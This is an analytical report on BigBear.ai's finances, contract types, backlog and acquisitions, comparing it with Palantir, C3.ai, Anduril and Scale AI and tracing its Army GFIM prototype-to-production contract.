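# BigBear.ai's place in US military AI adoption alongside Palantir, C3.ai and Anduril

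## What BigBear.ai sells and how it is paid

BigBear.ai Holdings, Inc. sells artificial-intelligence software, and the labor of the engineers and analysts who build and run it, mostly to the US government. Its customers include military organizations, intelligence agencies and the agencies that screen people and cargo at the border. The company is based in McLean, Virginia, and is listed on the New York Stock Exchange. It is one of several newer companies that sell AI tools to the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). The best known are Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, and Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous systems. C3.ai, which sells AI applications to businesses and governments, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training and testing models, compete for some of the same money.

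BigBear.ai is a small member of this group. It had revenue of $127.7 million in 2025 and 579 employees at the end of that year, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that listed US companies file with the securities regulator.

### History and products

The company grew out of a series of acquisitions that combined several government contractors (MarketBeat, 2025). It went public on 7 December 2021 by merging with a blank-check company, a listed shell that exists to buy a private business. It then made two large purchases, Pangiam in February 2024 and Ask Sage on 31 December 2025. Pangiam works on biometrics and digital identity for airports, airlines and government agencies, and Ask Sage is a platform that gives government users access to several language models. In January 2026 the company made a much smaller purchase, CargoSeer, an Israeli maker of software that helps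 customs officers read cargo scans.

BigBear.ai sells a broad range of products for a company of its size. ConductorOS connects cameras, sensors and other devices in the field and runs AI models on them, even without a link to a distant data center. The Pangiam line matches faces to identities. Other products simulate factories and supply chains or look for weaknesses in software. The company's "operational readiness" software is the closest to the Pentagon's planning work. It organizes data on people, equipment and supplies, forecasts shortages and compares courses of action.

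That last line is the clearest case of a decision-support tool, meaning software that gathers data, forecasts or ranks options for a person who makes the decision. Suppose an Army planner has to choose one of three brigades to relieve another in six months. Personnel records, vehicle maintenance records and training results sit in three separate systems. The tool combines them, estimates what share of each brigade's posts will be filled and vehicles ready by that date, and ranks the brigades, perhaps with a warning that the first choice depends on a delivery of spare parts in month four. Global Force Information Management, an Army project to replace older systems that track units, people and equipment, handles this kind of data. Much of the work in such a project is connecting the record systems and keeping them connected. People have to do this work, which directly affects how BigBear.ai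 earns its money.

### Three kinds of contract

BigBear.ai sorts its revenue by contract type. Under a time-and-materials contract, the customer pays an agreed rate for each hour worked, plus materials and other direct costs. Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the customer pays a set sum for a set piece of work. Under a cost-reimbursable contract, the customer covers allowable costs and pays a fee. In most of BigBear.ai's cost-reimbursable contracts, the fee is a fixed amount agreed at the start.

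The type of contract determines who pays when a job overruns. Suppose BigBear.ai expects a job to take 1,000 hours, at a cost to itself of $100 an hour, but it takes 1,200. If the company bills $130 an hour, the customer pays $156,000 instead of $130,000, and the company's profit rises from $30,000 to $36,000. If the price is fixed at $130,000, the profit falls to $10,000. Under cost reimbursement, the customer pays the extra $20,000, up to the amount it has funded, and the company's fee stays the same.

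In 2025 BigBear.ai took in $78.4 million from time-and-materials contracts, $31.6 million from fixed-price contracts and $17.6 million from cost-reimbursable contracts. Time-and-materials contracts made up 61% of the total, up from 55% in 2023. The US government paid $114.7 million, or 90%, of the total.

BigBear.ai may be a services company, but the 61% is not enough to show this, because contract type doesn't reveal how much revenue comes from labor. A fixed-price contract can cover six analysts for a year or a software subscription, and an hourly contract can cover the work of writing software.

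The accounting notes in the *Form 10-K* offer better evidence. They say that BigBear.ai's contracts typically include a significant service of integrating its products with the customer's own systems, and generally contain no separate license to use the underlying software independently. Further refinement after installation is generally billed by the hour. License sales made up at most $8.3 million of 2025 revenue, or 6.5%. That figure covers everything the company booked as revenue on delivery, which is how it books software licenses, and includes other firms' products that it resold. It excludes hosted subscriptions, because the company spreads that revenue over the subscription period. But BigBear.ai acquired Ask Sage, its main addition in subscriptions, on the last day of the year, so Ask Sage contributed almost nothing to the 2025 accounts.

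BigBear.ai's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the work, was also low for a software business, at 22% in 2025. The direct costs are primarily the pay and benefits of the people who do the work. Software costs little to copy once written, so a company living off licenses would normally keep far more of its revenue. It is fair to exclude the $7.8 million of direct costs that was paid in shares, but the margin would still be only about 28%, far below a software company's.

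Revenue per employee was about $220,000, roughly what one person brings in by billing 1,900 hours a year at $116 an hour. This measure is cruder because it uses a year-end headcount, which may include staff who had just arrived with Ask Sage and omits the outside contractors BigBear.ai also uses. Still, nothing in the figure suggests that BigBear.ai sells a product without also selling staff time.

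For 2025, "services company with some software of its own" seems a fair description of BigBear.ai. The company prefers "technology-led solutions organization", which means much the same thing. One strength of this model is that engineers with security clearances who already work in a customer's secure building are hard to find and replace. But hourly revenue grows mainly by adding people or raising rates, and a tool that saves hours also reduces the bill.

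### Ceiling, obligation and backlog

Announcements of defense contracts usually lead with the largest number, which is often the contract ceiling, or the most the government may spend under the contract. The government does not have to spend that much. An obligation is money it has legally committed, often in installments. The difference between the ceiling and total obligations can be largest under an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract, where the government places orders as it needs them, up to the ceiling. A company can hold such a contract for years and receive few orders.

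Backlog sits between these two figures. It is BigBear.ai's own estimate of awarded work not yet performed, including options the customer may never exercise and, in certain cases, awards the company expects on programs it already supports. A hypothetical five-year contract at $10 million a year might have one firm year and four optional ones, with $4 million committed by the government so far. The press release would give the contract's value as $50 million. BigBear.ai's backlog would also show $50 million, made up of $4 million funded, $6 million unfunded and $40 million in priced options.

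The company's real backlog, as the *Form 10-K* breaks it down, changed a great deal during 2025:

| Backlog, $ million | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Funded | 46.6 | 54.9 |
| Unfunded | 72.5 | 57.5 |
| Priced options, not exercised | 283.3 | 130.6 |
| Unpriced options, not exercised | 16.0 | 5.1 |
| Total | 418.3 | 248.1 |

Total backlog fell by $170 million, or about two-fifths, during the year. About nine-tenths of the fall was in priced options, which had never been secure, and funded backlog rose slightly. Even so, part of the loss was real. BigBear.ai performed $127.7 million of work, which would have reduced the opening backlog of $418.3 million to $290.6 million if nothing else had changed. The year ended at $248.1 million, $42.5 million lower, because cancellations, lapsed options and lower estimates outweighed new awards.

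Most of the decline in backlog came late in 2025. BigBear.ai reported a backlog of $376 million as of 30 September 2025 in a results release carried by Business Wire (2025). Three months later it was $128 million lower, although the company had performed only $27.3 million of work in the quarter. A net total of about $100 million of expected work had therefore left the backlog without being performed.

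BigBear.ai's annual report also gives a stricter figure, the contract revenue it still has to earn on orders in hand, which accounting rules require companies to state. This was $8.2 million at the end of 2025, a small fraction even of its funded backlog. The figure is probably so low because the rules let companies leave out work they bill by the hour. If so, this is another sign that little of BigBear.ai's business consists of fixed deliverables.

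### Few customers, and contracts they can end

Four customers, which the company does not name, supplied 51% of its revenue in 2025, and the largest accounted for 16%. Revenue from a large customer can fall quickly. "Customer B" paid $25.7 million in 2024 and $10.6 million in 2025, a drop equal to half of the company's total revenue decline that year. "Customer A", the largest in 2023, paid $33.3 million that year and $21.3 million in 2024. The company lists only a dash for it in 2025, which may mean a small sum rather than none.

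Government contracts generally let the customer terminate for convenience, which means it can cancel even if the contractor is not at fault. BigBear.ai can then usually recover the costs it has incurred or committed to, its settlement expenses and the profit on work already done. It cannot claim the profit it expected on the remaining work. Often an agency doesn't need to terminate, because it can decline the next option year or order less.

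Changes in Army programs hurt BigBear.ai's revenue the most in 2025. The company began the year expecting revenue of $160 million to $180 million, according to its first-quarter release (carried by Earnings Whispers). It later cut the range to $125 million to $140 million because the Army was consolidating programs, 24/7 Wall St. (2025) reported. Revenue for the year was near the bottom of the lower range and 19% below 2024. The fourth quarter was the worst, with revenue down 38% from a year earlier and a gross margin of 20.3%. *BigBear.ai Announces Fourth Quarter 2025 Results; Releases 2026 Financial Outlook* (2026) attributes the drop in revenue to lower volume on Army programs, and the lower margin to the absence of some unusually profitable one-time contracts from late 2024.

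BigBear.ai also had to write down assets as its expectations fell. When one company buys another for more than its identifiable assets are worth, it records the difference as goodwill, and it must reduce that figure (an "impairment") if the business no longer supports it. The reduction doesn't use any cash. BigBear.ai wrote off $70.6 million of goodwill in the second quarter of 2025 after changing its forecasts. In December it wrote off another $53.4 million of intangible assets, a category that includes acquired technology and customer relationships. It attributed the December charge to certain US government contracts that had led it to lower its forecasts.

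These 2025 write-downs are more informative about the business than an $85.0 million charge in 2024, because they followed from work that the company no longer expected to get. The 2024 charge resulted largely from changes in BigBear.ai's share price. The company had agreed to buy Pangiam with shares worth $70 million at the time. Its share price more than doubled before the deal closed, so the accounts recorded a purchase of $210.8 million. When the shares fell back, BigBear.ai wrote off much of the excess.

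Even without impairments, the operating loss for 2025 would have been about $90 million, because selling and administrative costs alone ($95.1 million) were more than three times the gross profit. BigBear.ai covered the shortfall with money from investors, selling 142 million new shares during the year for $637 million, about five times what its customers paid it.

### Ask Sage and the recovery of 2026

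BigBear.ai spent part of that money on Ask Sage. The two companies had agreed on $250 million; after adjustments BigBear.ai paid $271.6 million and received $33.4 million of cash that Ask Sage held. It had wanted to pay in shares, but its shareholders did not approve the necessary increase in share count, so it sold bonds from its investment portfolio and paid in cash. The net price of about $238 million was high relative to Ask Sage's revenue. BigBear.ai's annual report gives combined revenue for 2025 as if it had already owned Ask Sage, and the difference from the reported figure implies that Ask Sage had about $15 million in revenue that year, up from about $3 million in 2024. When BigBear.ai announced the deal, it cited about $25 million in annual recurring revenue, which measures the yearly value of subscriptions rather than revenue already earned. The net price was about 16 times Ask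 Sage's implied 2025 revenue, or about 10 times its annual recurring revenue.

BigBear.ai's results for 2026 look much better than for 2025. In *BigBear.ai (NYSE: BBAI) Surges Past Revenue Estimates*, David Prior (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $43.6 million and a gross margin of 31.2%, almost nine percentage points higher than a year before. Backlog reached $330 million, up from the $270 million Prior reported in September 2026 in *BigBear.ai (NYSE: BBAI) Backlog Hits $270M*. Only 23% of the $330 million, or about $76 million, was funded. The company announced more than $225 million of contract wins since the second quarter, but backlog rose by only $60 million. Work performed accounts for $44 million of the difference. Some of the wins were recompetes, in which a contractor bids again for work it already holds, and these may add less to backlog than their announced value.

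BigBear.ai does not report Ask Sage as a separate segment, but the two figures for its size allow an estimate of how much of the company's growth came from buying it. The last two columns of the table below show the change in the older business if Ask Sage brought in revenue at an even pace of $15 million or $25 million a year. The 2026 revenue figures come from Quartr's *BigBear.ai (BBAI) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) for the first quarter, Ewan Scott's *BigBear.ai (NYSE: BBAI) Scores Contract Wins And Deployments* (2026) for the second, and Prior for the third. The figures for the second and third quarters of 2025 are calculated from reported growth and the annual total.

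| $ million | 2025 | 2026 | Change | Older business, Ask Sage at $15m | Older business, Ask Sage at $25m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 34.8 | 34.4 | −0.4 | −4.2 | −6.6 |
| Second quarter | 32.5 | 36.7 | +4.2 | +0.4 | −2.0 |
| Third quarter | 33.1 | 43.6 | +10.5 | +6.7 | +4.2 |

On either assumption, the older business shrank over the first half of 2026 and grew in the third quarter. Ask Sage could explain all of the third-quarter growth only if its revenue was running at about $42 million a year. That is possible for a product that grew fivefold in 2025, but it is well above the company's own figure at the time of the deal. BigBear.ai now expects full-year revenue of $150 million to $165 million. The midpoint is 23% above 2025 revenue, or 10% above if Ask Sage is included in the 2025 figure. It is also slightly below the company's 2024 revenue, which did not include Ask Sage.

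BigBear.ai's revenue grew by 2% in 2024 only because the company had bought Pangiam, which supplied $38.7 million of the total. Revenue from the rest of the company fell by 23%, partly because an Air Force program had wound down in 2023.

It is less clear whether subscriptions are changing the mix. Prior calls the generative AI platform a primary driver of the higher margin, and the timing is consistent with this. Gross margin rose from 20.3% in the last quarter before the Ask Sage purchase to 34% in the first quarter after it. AllMind's *Q2 2026 BigBear.ai Holdings Inc Earnings Call* (2026) records a gain of 7.81 percentage points for the second quarter over the same quarter of 2025. Customers have also begun to pay more in advance. Ask Sage brought $11.6 million in customer prepayments, when the rest of the company held about $3 million.

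Between the first and third quarters, the gross margin fell from 34% to 31.2% while revenue rose by $9.2 million. Gross profit rose by only about $1.9 million, or roughly 21 cents per dollar of added revenue, almost exactly what the older business earned in 2025. The simplest explanation is that the growth came largely from the older kind of work, but Ask Sage also relies on other companies' language models, so its costs may rise with use. The first quarter's higher margin is also weak evidence of a lasting change. BigBear.ai reached a margin of 37.4% at the end of 2024, before it owned Ask Sage, because of a few contracts that did not recur. The Pentagon also launched its own generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, in the month the Ask Sage purchase closed.

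BigBear.ai also recorded another goodwill impairment in the third quarter of 2026, of $76.7 million. It made up most of the operating loss of nearly $100 million reported in Scott (2026), *BigBear.ai (NYSE: BBAI) Posts $100 Million Operating Loss*. Prior attributes the charge to a change in forecasts "rather than deterioration in core operating performance". This is little reassurance, because the value of goodwill depends on forecasts, and the company lowered some part of its longer-term expectations in the same quarter in which it raised its revenue forecast for the year. At the end of 2025 BigBear.ai carried $241.1 million of goodwill, of which $192.7 million came from Ask Sage and $48.4 million from earlier acquisitions. Even if the company had written off all of the older goodwill and the entire $5 million price of CargoSeer, more than $20 million of the charge would remain. Companies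 test goodwill by business unit rather than by acquisition, so the charge can't be attributed to Ask Sage alone, but BigBear.ai had probably lost part of the value it recorded for Ask Sage less than a year after the deal.

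## How BigBear.ai compares with Palantir, C3.ai, Anduril and Scale AI

BigBear.ai has the lowest revenue of the five companies, but the size of the gap depends on whether total revenue or US government revenue is compared. US government revenue excludes private and foreign customers, who matter a great deal to Palantir and very little to BigBear.ai. It also includes non-military work, such as BigBear.ai's for border agencies and Palantir's for health and immigration agencies. Gross margin and research spending are better guides than revenue to the kind of business a company runs.

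Palantir, C3.ai and BigBear.ai are listed companies and publish audited accounts. Anduril and Scale AI are private, and their revenue figures come from press reports that outsiders can't check against accounts. In the table, A marks audited figures, C marks figures stated by the company, and P marks figures reported by the press.

| $ million unless marked | Annual revenue | Recent quarter's revenue | US government revenue | Gross margin | Staff |
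|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBear.ai | 127.7 (2025, A) | 43.6 (July–Sept 2026, C) | 114.7 (2025, A) | 22% (2025, A) | 579 (end of 2025, C) |
| Palantir | 4,475 (2025, A) | 2,313 (July–Sept 2026, C) | 1,855 (2025, C) | 82% (2025, A) | about 3,900 (end of 2024, C) |
| C3.ai | 389 (year to April 2025, A) | 53 (Nov 2025–Jan 2026, C) | – | 61% (year to April 2025, A) | about 1,200 (April 2025, C) |
| Anduril | about 1,000 (2024, P) | – | – | – | – |
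| Scale AI | about 870 (2024, P) | – | – | – | about 1,200 (July 2025, P) |

Anduril has been growing quickly and is probably much larger now than its 2024 figure suggests. C3.ai's row overstates its current size because the company has been shrinking.

Research spending differs more among the three listed companies than revenue does. BigBear.ai spent about $11 million on research and development in 2024, or 7% of its revenue. Palantir spent about $508 million, or 18%. C3.ai spent more than $200 million in the year to April 2025, over half of its revenue. That rate is hard to sustain, but companies spend this way when they expect to sell the same product many times.

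Contract ceilings are a poor substitute for any of these figures, as C3.ai's recent history shows. In May 2025 the Air Force raised the ceiling on its main contract with the company from $100 million to $450 million, which allowed it to spend more. But C3.ai's total quarterly revenue fell by about half, from about $109 million in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $53 million in the quarter that ended in January 2026.

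Market value is misleading too, in this case because it reflects what investors expect. BigBear.ai's *Form 10-K* gives its market value as $2.4 billion in December 2025, about 19 times its revenue for the year. That value included $461.5 million of cash and investments, most of it raised by selling new shares, which can increase a company's market value even if it wins no contracts.

### Palantir

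Palantir's software joins an organization's scattered records into one model of its people, equipment and operations, which staff can search, analyze and act on. Customers mostly pay by subscription, and Palantir's engineers help them set up the software. Palantir has an enterprise agreement with the Army and works on Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding targets in imagery and other data.

Palantir's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $2.313 billion, up 96% from a year earlier. US customers paid $1.937 billion of it, according to 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the results call. Commercial customers worldwide paid $1.168 billion, which leaves $1.145 billion, or just under half, from governments. The US government paid $953 million, or 41% of the total, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *米パランティア7〜9月期、売上高96％増の23億ドル 米国商業部門が政府部門を初めて上回る* (2026).

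*Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that US businesses paid Palantir more than the US government did. Revenue from the US government nearly doubled from a year earlier, when the published growth rates imply it was about $488 million. US commercial revenue grew faster, by 148%.

Set against that single quarter of US government revenue, BigBear.ai's revenue for the whole of 2025 comes to 13%:

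127.7 ÷ 953 = 0.134

In the third quarter of 2026, Palantir took a little over 12 days to earn as much from the US government as BigBear.ai had in all of 2025. This comparison is slightly unfair to BigBear.ai, because Palantir's government business had almost doubled since 2025. With 2025 figures for both companies, the answer is about 23 days. BigBear.ai's recovery in 2026 does not change the gap much, since its third-quarter revenue from all customers was less than a twentieth of what Palantir received from the US government in the same three months.

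The total value of the contracts Palantir signed rose by only 6%, to $2.92 billion, in the quarter when its revenue nearly doubled, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir Q3 2026* (2026) points out. This figure assumes that customers exercise every option and never cancel. It was about 2.3 times quarterly revenue a year earlier and is now about 1.3 times. The lower ratio might be an early sign of slower growth, or it might only reflect when a few large deals closed. Palantir's management evidently expects growth to continue, since it raised its 2026 revenue forecast to about $8.53 billion.

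Palantir and BigBear.ai overlap in one area of Army work, software for analyzing records of personnel, equipment and readiness. Palantir supplies a platform called Army Vantage, and an Army office that already has it has less reason to pay for BigBear.ai's readiness software. The two companies have also been partners under a 2022 agreement. Such partnerships are common among defense contractors, so the distinction between competitor and partner is less clear than in most markets.

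### C3.ai

C3.ai sells ready-made applications that predict things such as equipment failures, energy use and fraud, mostly to large industrial companies. Its main military product is the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA). The Air Force uses it to estimate from sensor readings and maintenance records which aircraft parts are likely to fail soon, so that mechanics can replace them during scheduled work, before they ground an aircraft far from its base. PANDA is the Air Force's system of record for predictive maintenance, the official source that other offices are supposed to rely on. The contract with the $450 million ceiling pays for this work and runs to 2029.

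C3.ai earned 84% of its revenue from subscriptions in the year to April 2025, so its revenue is much more like a software firm's than BigBear.ai's is. Even so, its sales fell sharply around the time its founder, Thomas Siebel, stepped down as chief executive in September 2025 because of his health. Gross margin fell to 38% in the quarter that ended in July 2025, because many of the costs of supporting customers remained as revenue shrank. Reuters reported in November 2025 that C3.ai was exploring a sale. In February 2026 the company forecast revenue of about $250 million for the year to April 2026, a drop of more than a third, and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff.

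Like BigBear.ai's readiness software, PANDA is a decision-support tool that forecasts what equipment will be available. PANDA predicts whether a given pump on a given aircraft will last another month, while BigBear.ai's software forecasts the readiness of whole units. The two companies could bid for the same job, but usually one would supply data that the other could use.

### Anduril

Anduril makes drones, surveillance towers, interceptors and other military hardware, and connects them with software called Lattice. Lattice merges feeds from radars, cameras and aircraft into one picture, identifies objects in it and lets one operator direct several machines at once. Anduril usually develops a product with its investors' money and then offers it at a set price, while traditional weapons makers more often have the government pay for development. Anduril therefore takes on more of the financial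 risk and keeps more of any profit.

Anduril's largest agreement with the Army, from March 2026, is worth up to $20 billion over up to ten years. The Army described it as a way to combine more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements for Anduril's hardware, software and services. If the Army spent the full amount evenly over ten years, it would spend $2 billion a year.

An earlier Army project shows how far spending can fall short of a contract's ceiling. In 2021 the Army chose Microsoft to produce augmented-reality headsets for soldiers under an agreement worth up to about $22 billion. The Army had planned to buy about 120,000 headsets, but early versions gave some soldiers headaches and nausea, and it bought only about 10,000 before turning to a successor. Anduril took over the agreement in 2025, but the $22 billion ceiling doesn't show how much business it inherited.

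BigBear.ai's ConductorOS does a similar job to Anduril's Lattice, but Anduril sells Lattice together with the drones and towers it controls. BigBear.ai makes no machines, so it could not bid for most of what Anduril sells. The opening for ConductorOS is mainly with military units that have equipment from many suppliers and want neutral software to connect it. That need is real but narrow, and Lattice also accepts other companies' equipment.

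### Scale AI

Scale AI began with data labeling. To train a model to find tanks in satellite images, for example, people have to mark the tanks in thousands of images, and Scale AI organizes the workers and software to do this. It later added platforms where customers run and test language models. Most of its revenue has come from technology companies. Bloomberg put its 2024 revenue at about $870 million.

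Two of Scale AI's Pentagon projects are closer to BigBear.ai's work than anything Anduril does. The first is Thunderforge, a prototype for military planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office for buying commercial technology, awarded it to a team led by Scale AI in March 2025. Planners at a command headquarters have to turn a commander's aim into a detailed plan, compare it with alternatives and identify what could go wrong, which can take weeks. Thunderforge uses language models to draft and compare courses of action and runs simulations to test them. The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Anduril and Microsoft joined the team, so at least two of BigBear.ai's supposed rivals were working together on the project that most resembles BigBear.ai's planning tools.

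The other project is with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads AI adoption in the Pentagon. In September 2025 the CDAO signed an agreement with Scale AI that lets military organizations buy up to $100 million of its data and generative AI tools, including for top-secret networks. The office had earlier chosen Scale AI to develop methods for testing language models.

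Here BigBear.ai competes directly, because its Ask Sage platform also runs on classified networks. BigBear.ai counted 100,000 Defense Department users in January 2026, and Prior lists the FBI, NASA and the Department of Energy among the agencies that have joined since the purchase. An office that wants one such platform is unlikely to pay for both, and it may pay for neither now that the Pentagon has GenAI.mil.

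Meta's investment in Scale AI makes Scale AI's strength harder to estimate. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake, which valued Scale AI at about $29 billion, or 33 times its revenue the year before. But Meta also hired Alexandr Wang, Scale AI's founder and chief executive, and some of his colleagues, so part of the price was for people who then left. Google and other AI developers that competed with Meta had reason to move their data work elsewhere, and in July Scale AI cut 200 jobs, about 14% of its staff. The CDAO agreement came later, so the Pentagon evidently did not consider Meta's stake disqualifying.

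### Who BigBear.ai's true peers are

Two companies compete directly if the same customer would choose between them for the same money. By this test, BigBear.ai competes with Scale AI over language-model platforms, with Palantir over readiness data and, to a lesser degree, with both over planning. It seldom competes with C3.ai and almost never with Anduril. These overlaps involve the products BigBear.ai promotes most, but it faces different competitors in the services that earned most of its 2025 revenue.

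In its annual report, BigBear.ai names no competitors but lists them by category: system integrators that build custom software, agencies' own IT departments, software vendors, and cloud providers that offer AI tools. It adds that customers often try to assemble their own decision-support systems "before turning to BigBear.ai". Palantir and C3.ai fit under software vendors. The company separately mentions government contractors and integrators that build custom solutions in the same industries. These include firms such as CACI, SAIC and Booz Allen Hamilton, which supply government agencies with very large numbers of security-cleared engineers and analysts.

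Suppose an Army headquarters has $5 million a year to improve its readiness forecasts. It could assign its own programmers, pay CACI for 20 cleared specialists at $250,000 each, or buy more use of a Palantir platform the Army already has, with a few engineers to adapt it. BigBear.ai's offer would probably look most like CACI's, with a team of cleared people paid by the hour, plus some of BigBear.ai's own software to start from.

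BigBear.ai's gross margin was 22% in 2025, much closer to SAIC's, which is about 12%, than to Palantir's 82%. Some of the difference between BigBear.ai and SAIC may come from accounting, since large contractors tend to count more of their overhead as a direct cost of the work. BigBear.ai's recent awards also include two five-year subcontracts alongside SAIC and another contractor, Unissant, to support US Customs and Border Protection on targeting and risk assessment, according to Prior. Investment analysts sometimes group BigBear.ai with such contractors too. A note on BigBear.ai carried by Finviz listed CACI's results under peer releases, though such lists are often little more than a sector grouping.

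This comparison is weakest on size. CACI had revenue of about $8.6 billion in the year to June 2025, SAIC about $7.5 billion in the year to January 2025 and Booz Allen about $12 billion in the year to March 2025. All three were larger by revenue than Palantir was in 2025, and CACI was nearly 70 times the size of BigBear.ai. They are profitable on thin margins because they spread their overhead over so much work. SAIC's selling and administrative costs are around 5% of revenue, while BigBear.ai's were 74% in 2025. BigBear.ai has the low gross margin of an integrator but overhead that only a software company's margin could support.

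Some growth investors compare BigBear.ai with Palantir, and Scott describes their case as roughly that both companies are interested in AI and government contracts. Scott doubts the comparison because BigBear.ai is still losing money, but losses alone don't rule it out. Palantir was founded in 2003 and had its first profitable year in 2023. The two companies also sell in similar ways. Palantir sent so many engineers to work at customers' sites that for much of that time critics called it a consulting firm. BigBear.ai often installs a prototype at little or no charge, hoping that the customer will expand its use, and about two-thirds of its staff are engineers, analysts and other technical specialists.

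Palantir's loss-making years are a fairer comparison. In 2019, the last full year before it went public, Palantir lost $580 million on revenue of $743 million, but its gross margin was already 67% and it spent about 41% of revenue on research and development. It was losing money while it built a product that it could sell again at little extra cost. BigBear.ai's gross margin was 31.2% in its much-improved third quarter of 2026, and it spent only 7% of its revenue on research in 2024. Licenses made up no more than 6.5% of its 2025 revenue, so the statement in its annual report that it gets "a substantial percentage of our revenue" from customers buying its software can be true only if "software" includes hosted subscriptions and the labor of building and installing it.

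For now, BigBear.ai is closer to the integrators in what it does and how it is paid, and Ask Sage is the main reason to think this could change. The distinction matters to shareholders because it has a large effect on valuation. At the end of 2025, investors valued CACI, SAIC and Booz Allen at less than twice their annual revenue. At twice its 2025 revenue, including Ask Sage's, plus all its cash and investments, BigBear.ai would have been worth about $750 million, less than a third of its $2.4 billion market value.

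## How BigBear.ai's tools moved from prototype to use, or failed to

BigBear.ai often gives prototypes away, which makes sense only if customers later pay for the finished tool. A defense customer can pay in several ways, some of which commit it to much less than their names suggest.

### What each stage commits the government to

The Pentagon often funds prototype trials through an other transaction agreement (OTA), which is flexible and falls outside ordinary procurement rules. It usually pays in steps as the company reaches set milestones, and it doesn't have to buy the product after the trial. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the company completed the prototype successfully, the law allows it to give that company a production award without another competition.

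"Production" usually means manufacturing a tested design when the product is a weapon, but for software it means running the system live with real users and data. Agencies also sign production contracts to finish software that is not yet live. Either way, the government is committed only to the money it has obligated, plus some costs if it ends the contract early.

An enterprise agreement mainly makes ordering easier, by letting a whole service or department buy a supplier's products on terms settled in advance. Most are IDIQ contracts, so the government owes only a small guaranteed minimum until an office places an order.

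A program of record has its own continuing line in the defense budget. Officials plan its funding years ahead, although Congress still has to approve the money each year. This is the firmest commitment a tool can get, but the commitment is to the program, so the government can replace the supplier and keep the program.

### Global Force Information Management

The Army's Global Force Information Management project (GFIM) is the largest test of whether BigBear.ai could take a tool from prototype to use. *Global Force Information Management kicks off Phase 2 of data platform development* (St. Laurent and Scharbo, 2022) reports that the Army wanted one platform to replace 14 older systems and 26 subsystems, with up to 160,000 users. Planners would use it to decide what units the Army should have, and later to see which were ready and available to send.

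*Global Force Information Management Kicks Off Prototype Development Activities* (Christ, 2021) recorded that the Army awarded two competing prototypes in August 2021. BigBear.ai won one of them, Army Technology reported. The company was to use a low-code platform, on which developers assemble forms and workflows largely from ready-made parts. The first phase, which ended in May 2022, dealt with designing the future force, a job then spread over six older systems.

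BigBear.ai alone won the second phase, a $14.8 million contract, in September 2022. In its release on the award, the company described nine months of work with Palantir as "a leading partner". The team was to deliver a basic usable version of the force-design software and a prototype for mobilizing and deploying units.

A six-month, $8.5 million extension followed in June 2023 to move the prototype into the Army's cloud. Cooper's *BigBear.ai to Continue Developing Army's Global Force Information Management System* lists BigBear.ai's partners by then as Deloitte, Appian and Ignite IT, and does not mention Palantir. It also reports that the team had completed user acceptance testing, in which future users check that software does what they asked for. This is the best public evidence that BigBear.ai's version worked, though passing such a test falls well short of daily use.

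The schedule then slipped. In October 2023 the Army expected to deploy the system in late 2024, according to *Transforming Global Force Information Management Technology Across the Total Army* (O'Brien, 2023). The system was still unfinished when another nine months of development ended in October 2024.

That month BigBear.ai announced a five-year production contract worth $165 million. The award was sole-source, so no other company could bid, but it is weak evidence of how the product compared with others because the Army was using the route from a successful prototype to production. The company's release, *BigBear.ai Awarded 5-Year Production Contract Valued at $165 Million*, gives the main requirement as "to complete the delivery" of the system, so the Army had signed a production contract for software that still had to be built.

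The contract lasted about six months. HigherGov's *Definitive Contract W519TC24C0040*, an entry in a commercial database of federal procurement records, lists it as complete on 6 April 2025. The Army had obligated $3.9 million, or 2.4% of the $164.8 million ceiling. The first recorded end date was 29 December 2024, three months after the start, and the Army extended it once, by 14 weeks. The Army seems to have committed to only a few months at a time, although the contract was announced as lasting five years.

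| GFIM award to BigBear.ai | $ million | Months | $ million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second phase, 2022 | 14.8 | 9 | 1.6 |
| Extension, 2023 | 8.5 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Production contract, 2024, as announced | 165.2 | 60 | 2.8 |
| Production contract, 2024, as obligated | 3.9 | 6 | 0.6 |

The first two rows show announced values, and the Army may have paid less. Even so, the production contract probably brought in less per month than the prototype work before it. The $160.8 million that the Army never spent may explain much of the fall in BigBear.ai's backlog in 2025.

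### Why the Army stopped

In August 2025, BigBear.ai's chief executive, Kevin McAleenan, gave investors a partial explanation in the *Q2 2025 BigBear.ai Holdings Inc Earnings Call* (2025), blaming disruption in Army programs on the service's effort "to consolidate and modernize their data architecture". He said BigBear.ai would compete for a new GFIM contract and did not name any company that had taken its work.

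Palantir supplies Army Vantage, the platform on which the Army has been consolidating its data. In *Army Data Modernization and Centralization to Vantage* (2025), the U.S. Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told all Army organizations to begin moving their business and readiness data to Vantage and gave the major commands until 31 March 2026 to finish.

But Garciga signed that order on 26 September 2025, almost six months after BigBear.ai's contract ended, and it does not mention GFIM. He cited earlier guidance on data platforms from 1 March 2025, five weeks before the contract ended, so the policy could have been taking shape early enough to affect the contract. The dates alone do not establish that the Army gave BigBear.ai's work to Palantir.

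The Army also kept looking for someone to build GFIM, which it probably would not have done if Vantage had already replaced it. It issued a new call for proposals on 4 August 2025 and allowed two weeks for replies, according to SAM Daily's *Call for Solution for Global Force Information Management (GFIM) Objective Environment (OE)* (2025). An earlier industry day was for companies with experience of low-code and off-the-shelf software (SamSearch, 2025). In SamSearch's *Call for Solution for Global Force Information Management (GFIM) Objective Environment (OE)* (2025), the Army still says it will leave its older systems once GFIM is running, so BigBear.ai's version had evidently not replaced them after four years.

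GFIM's Army office merged with another on 1 August 2025 to form the Force Management product office under Sajjan George, according to Christ (2025), in *PEO Enterprise begins phased reorganization to enhance efficiency, capability delivery*. The Army's fiscal 2026 budget request still included GFIM, but HigherGov's *Information Technology Development* lists it without a separate figure, under a $125.7 million line shared by more than 23 programs.

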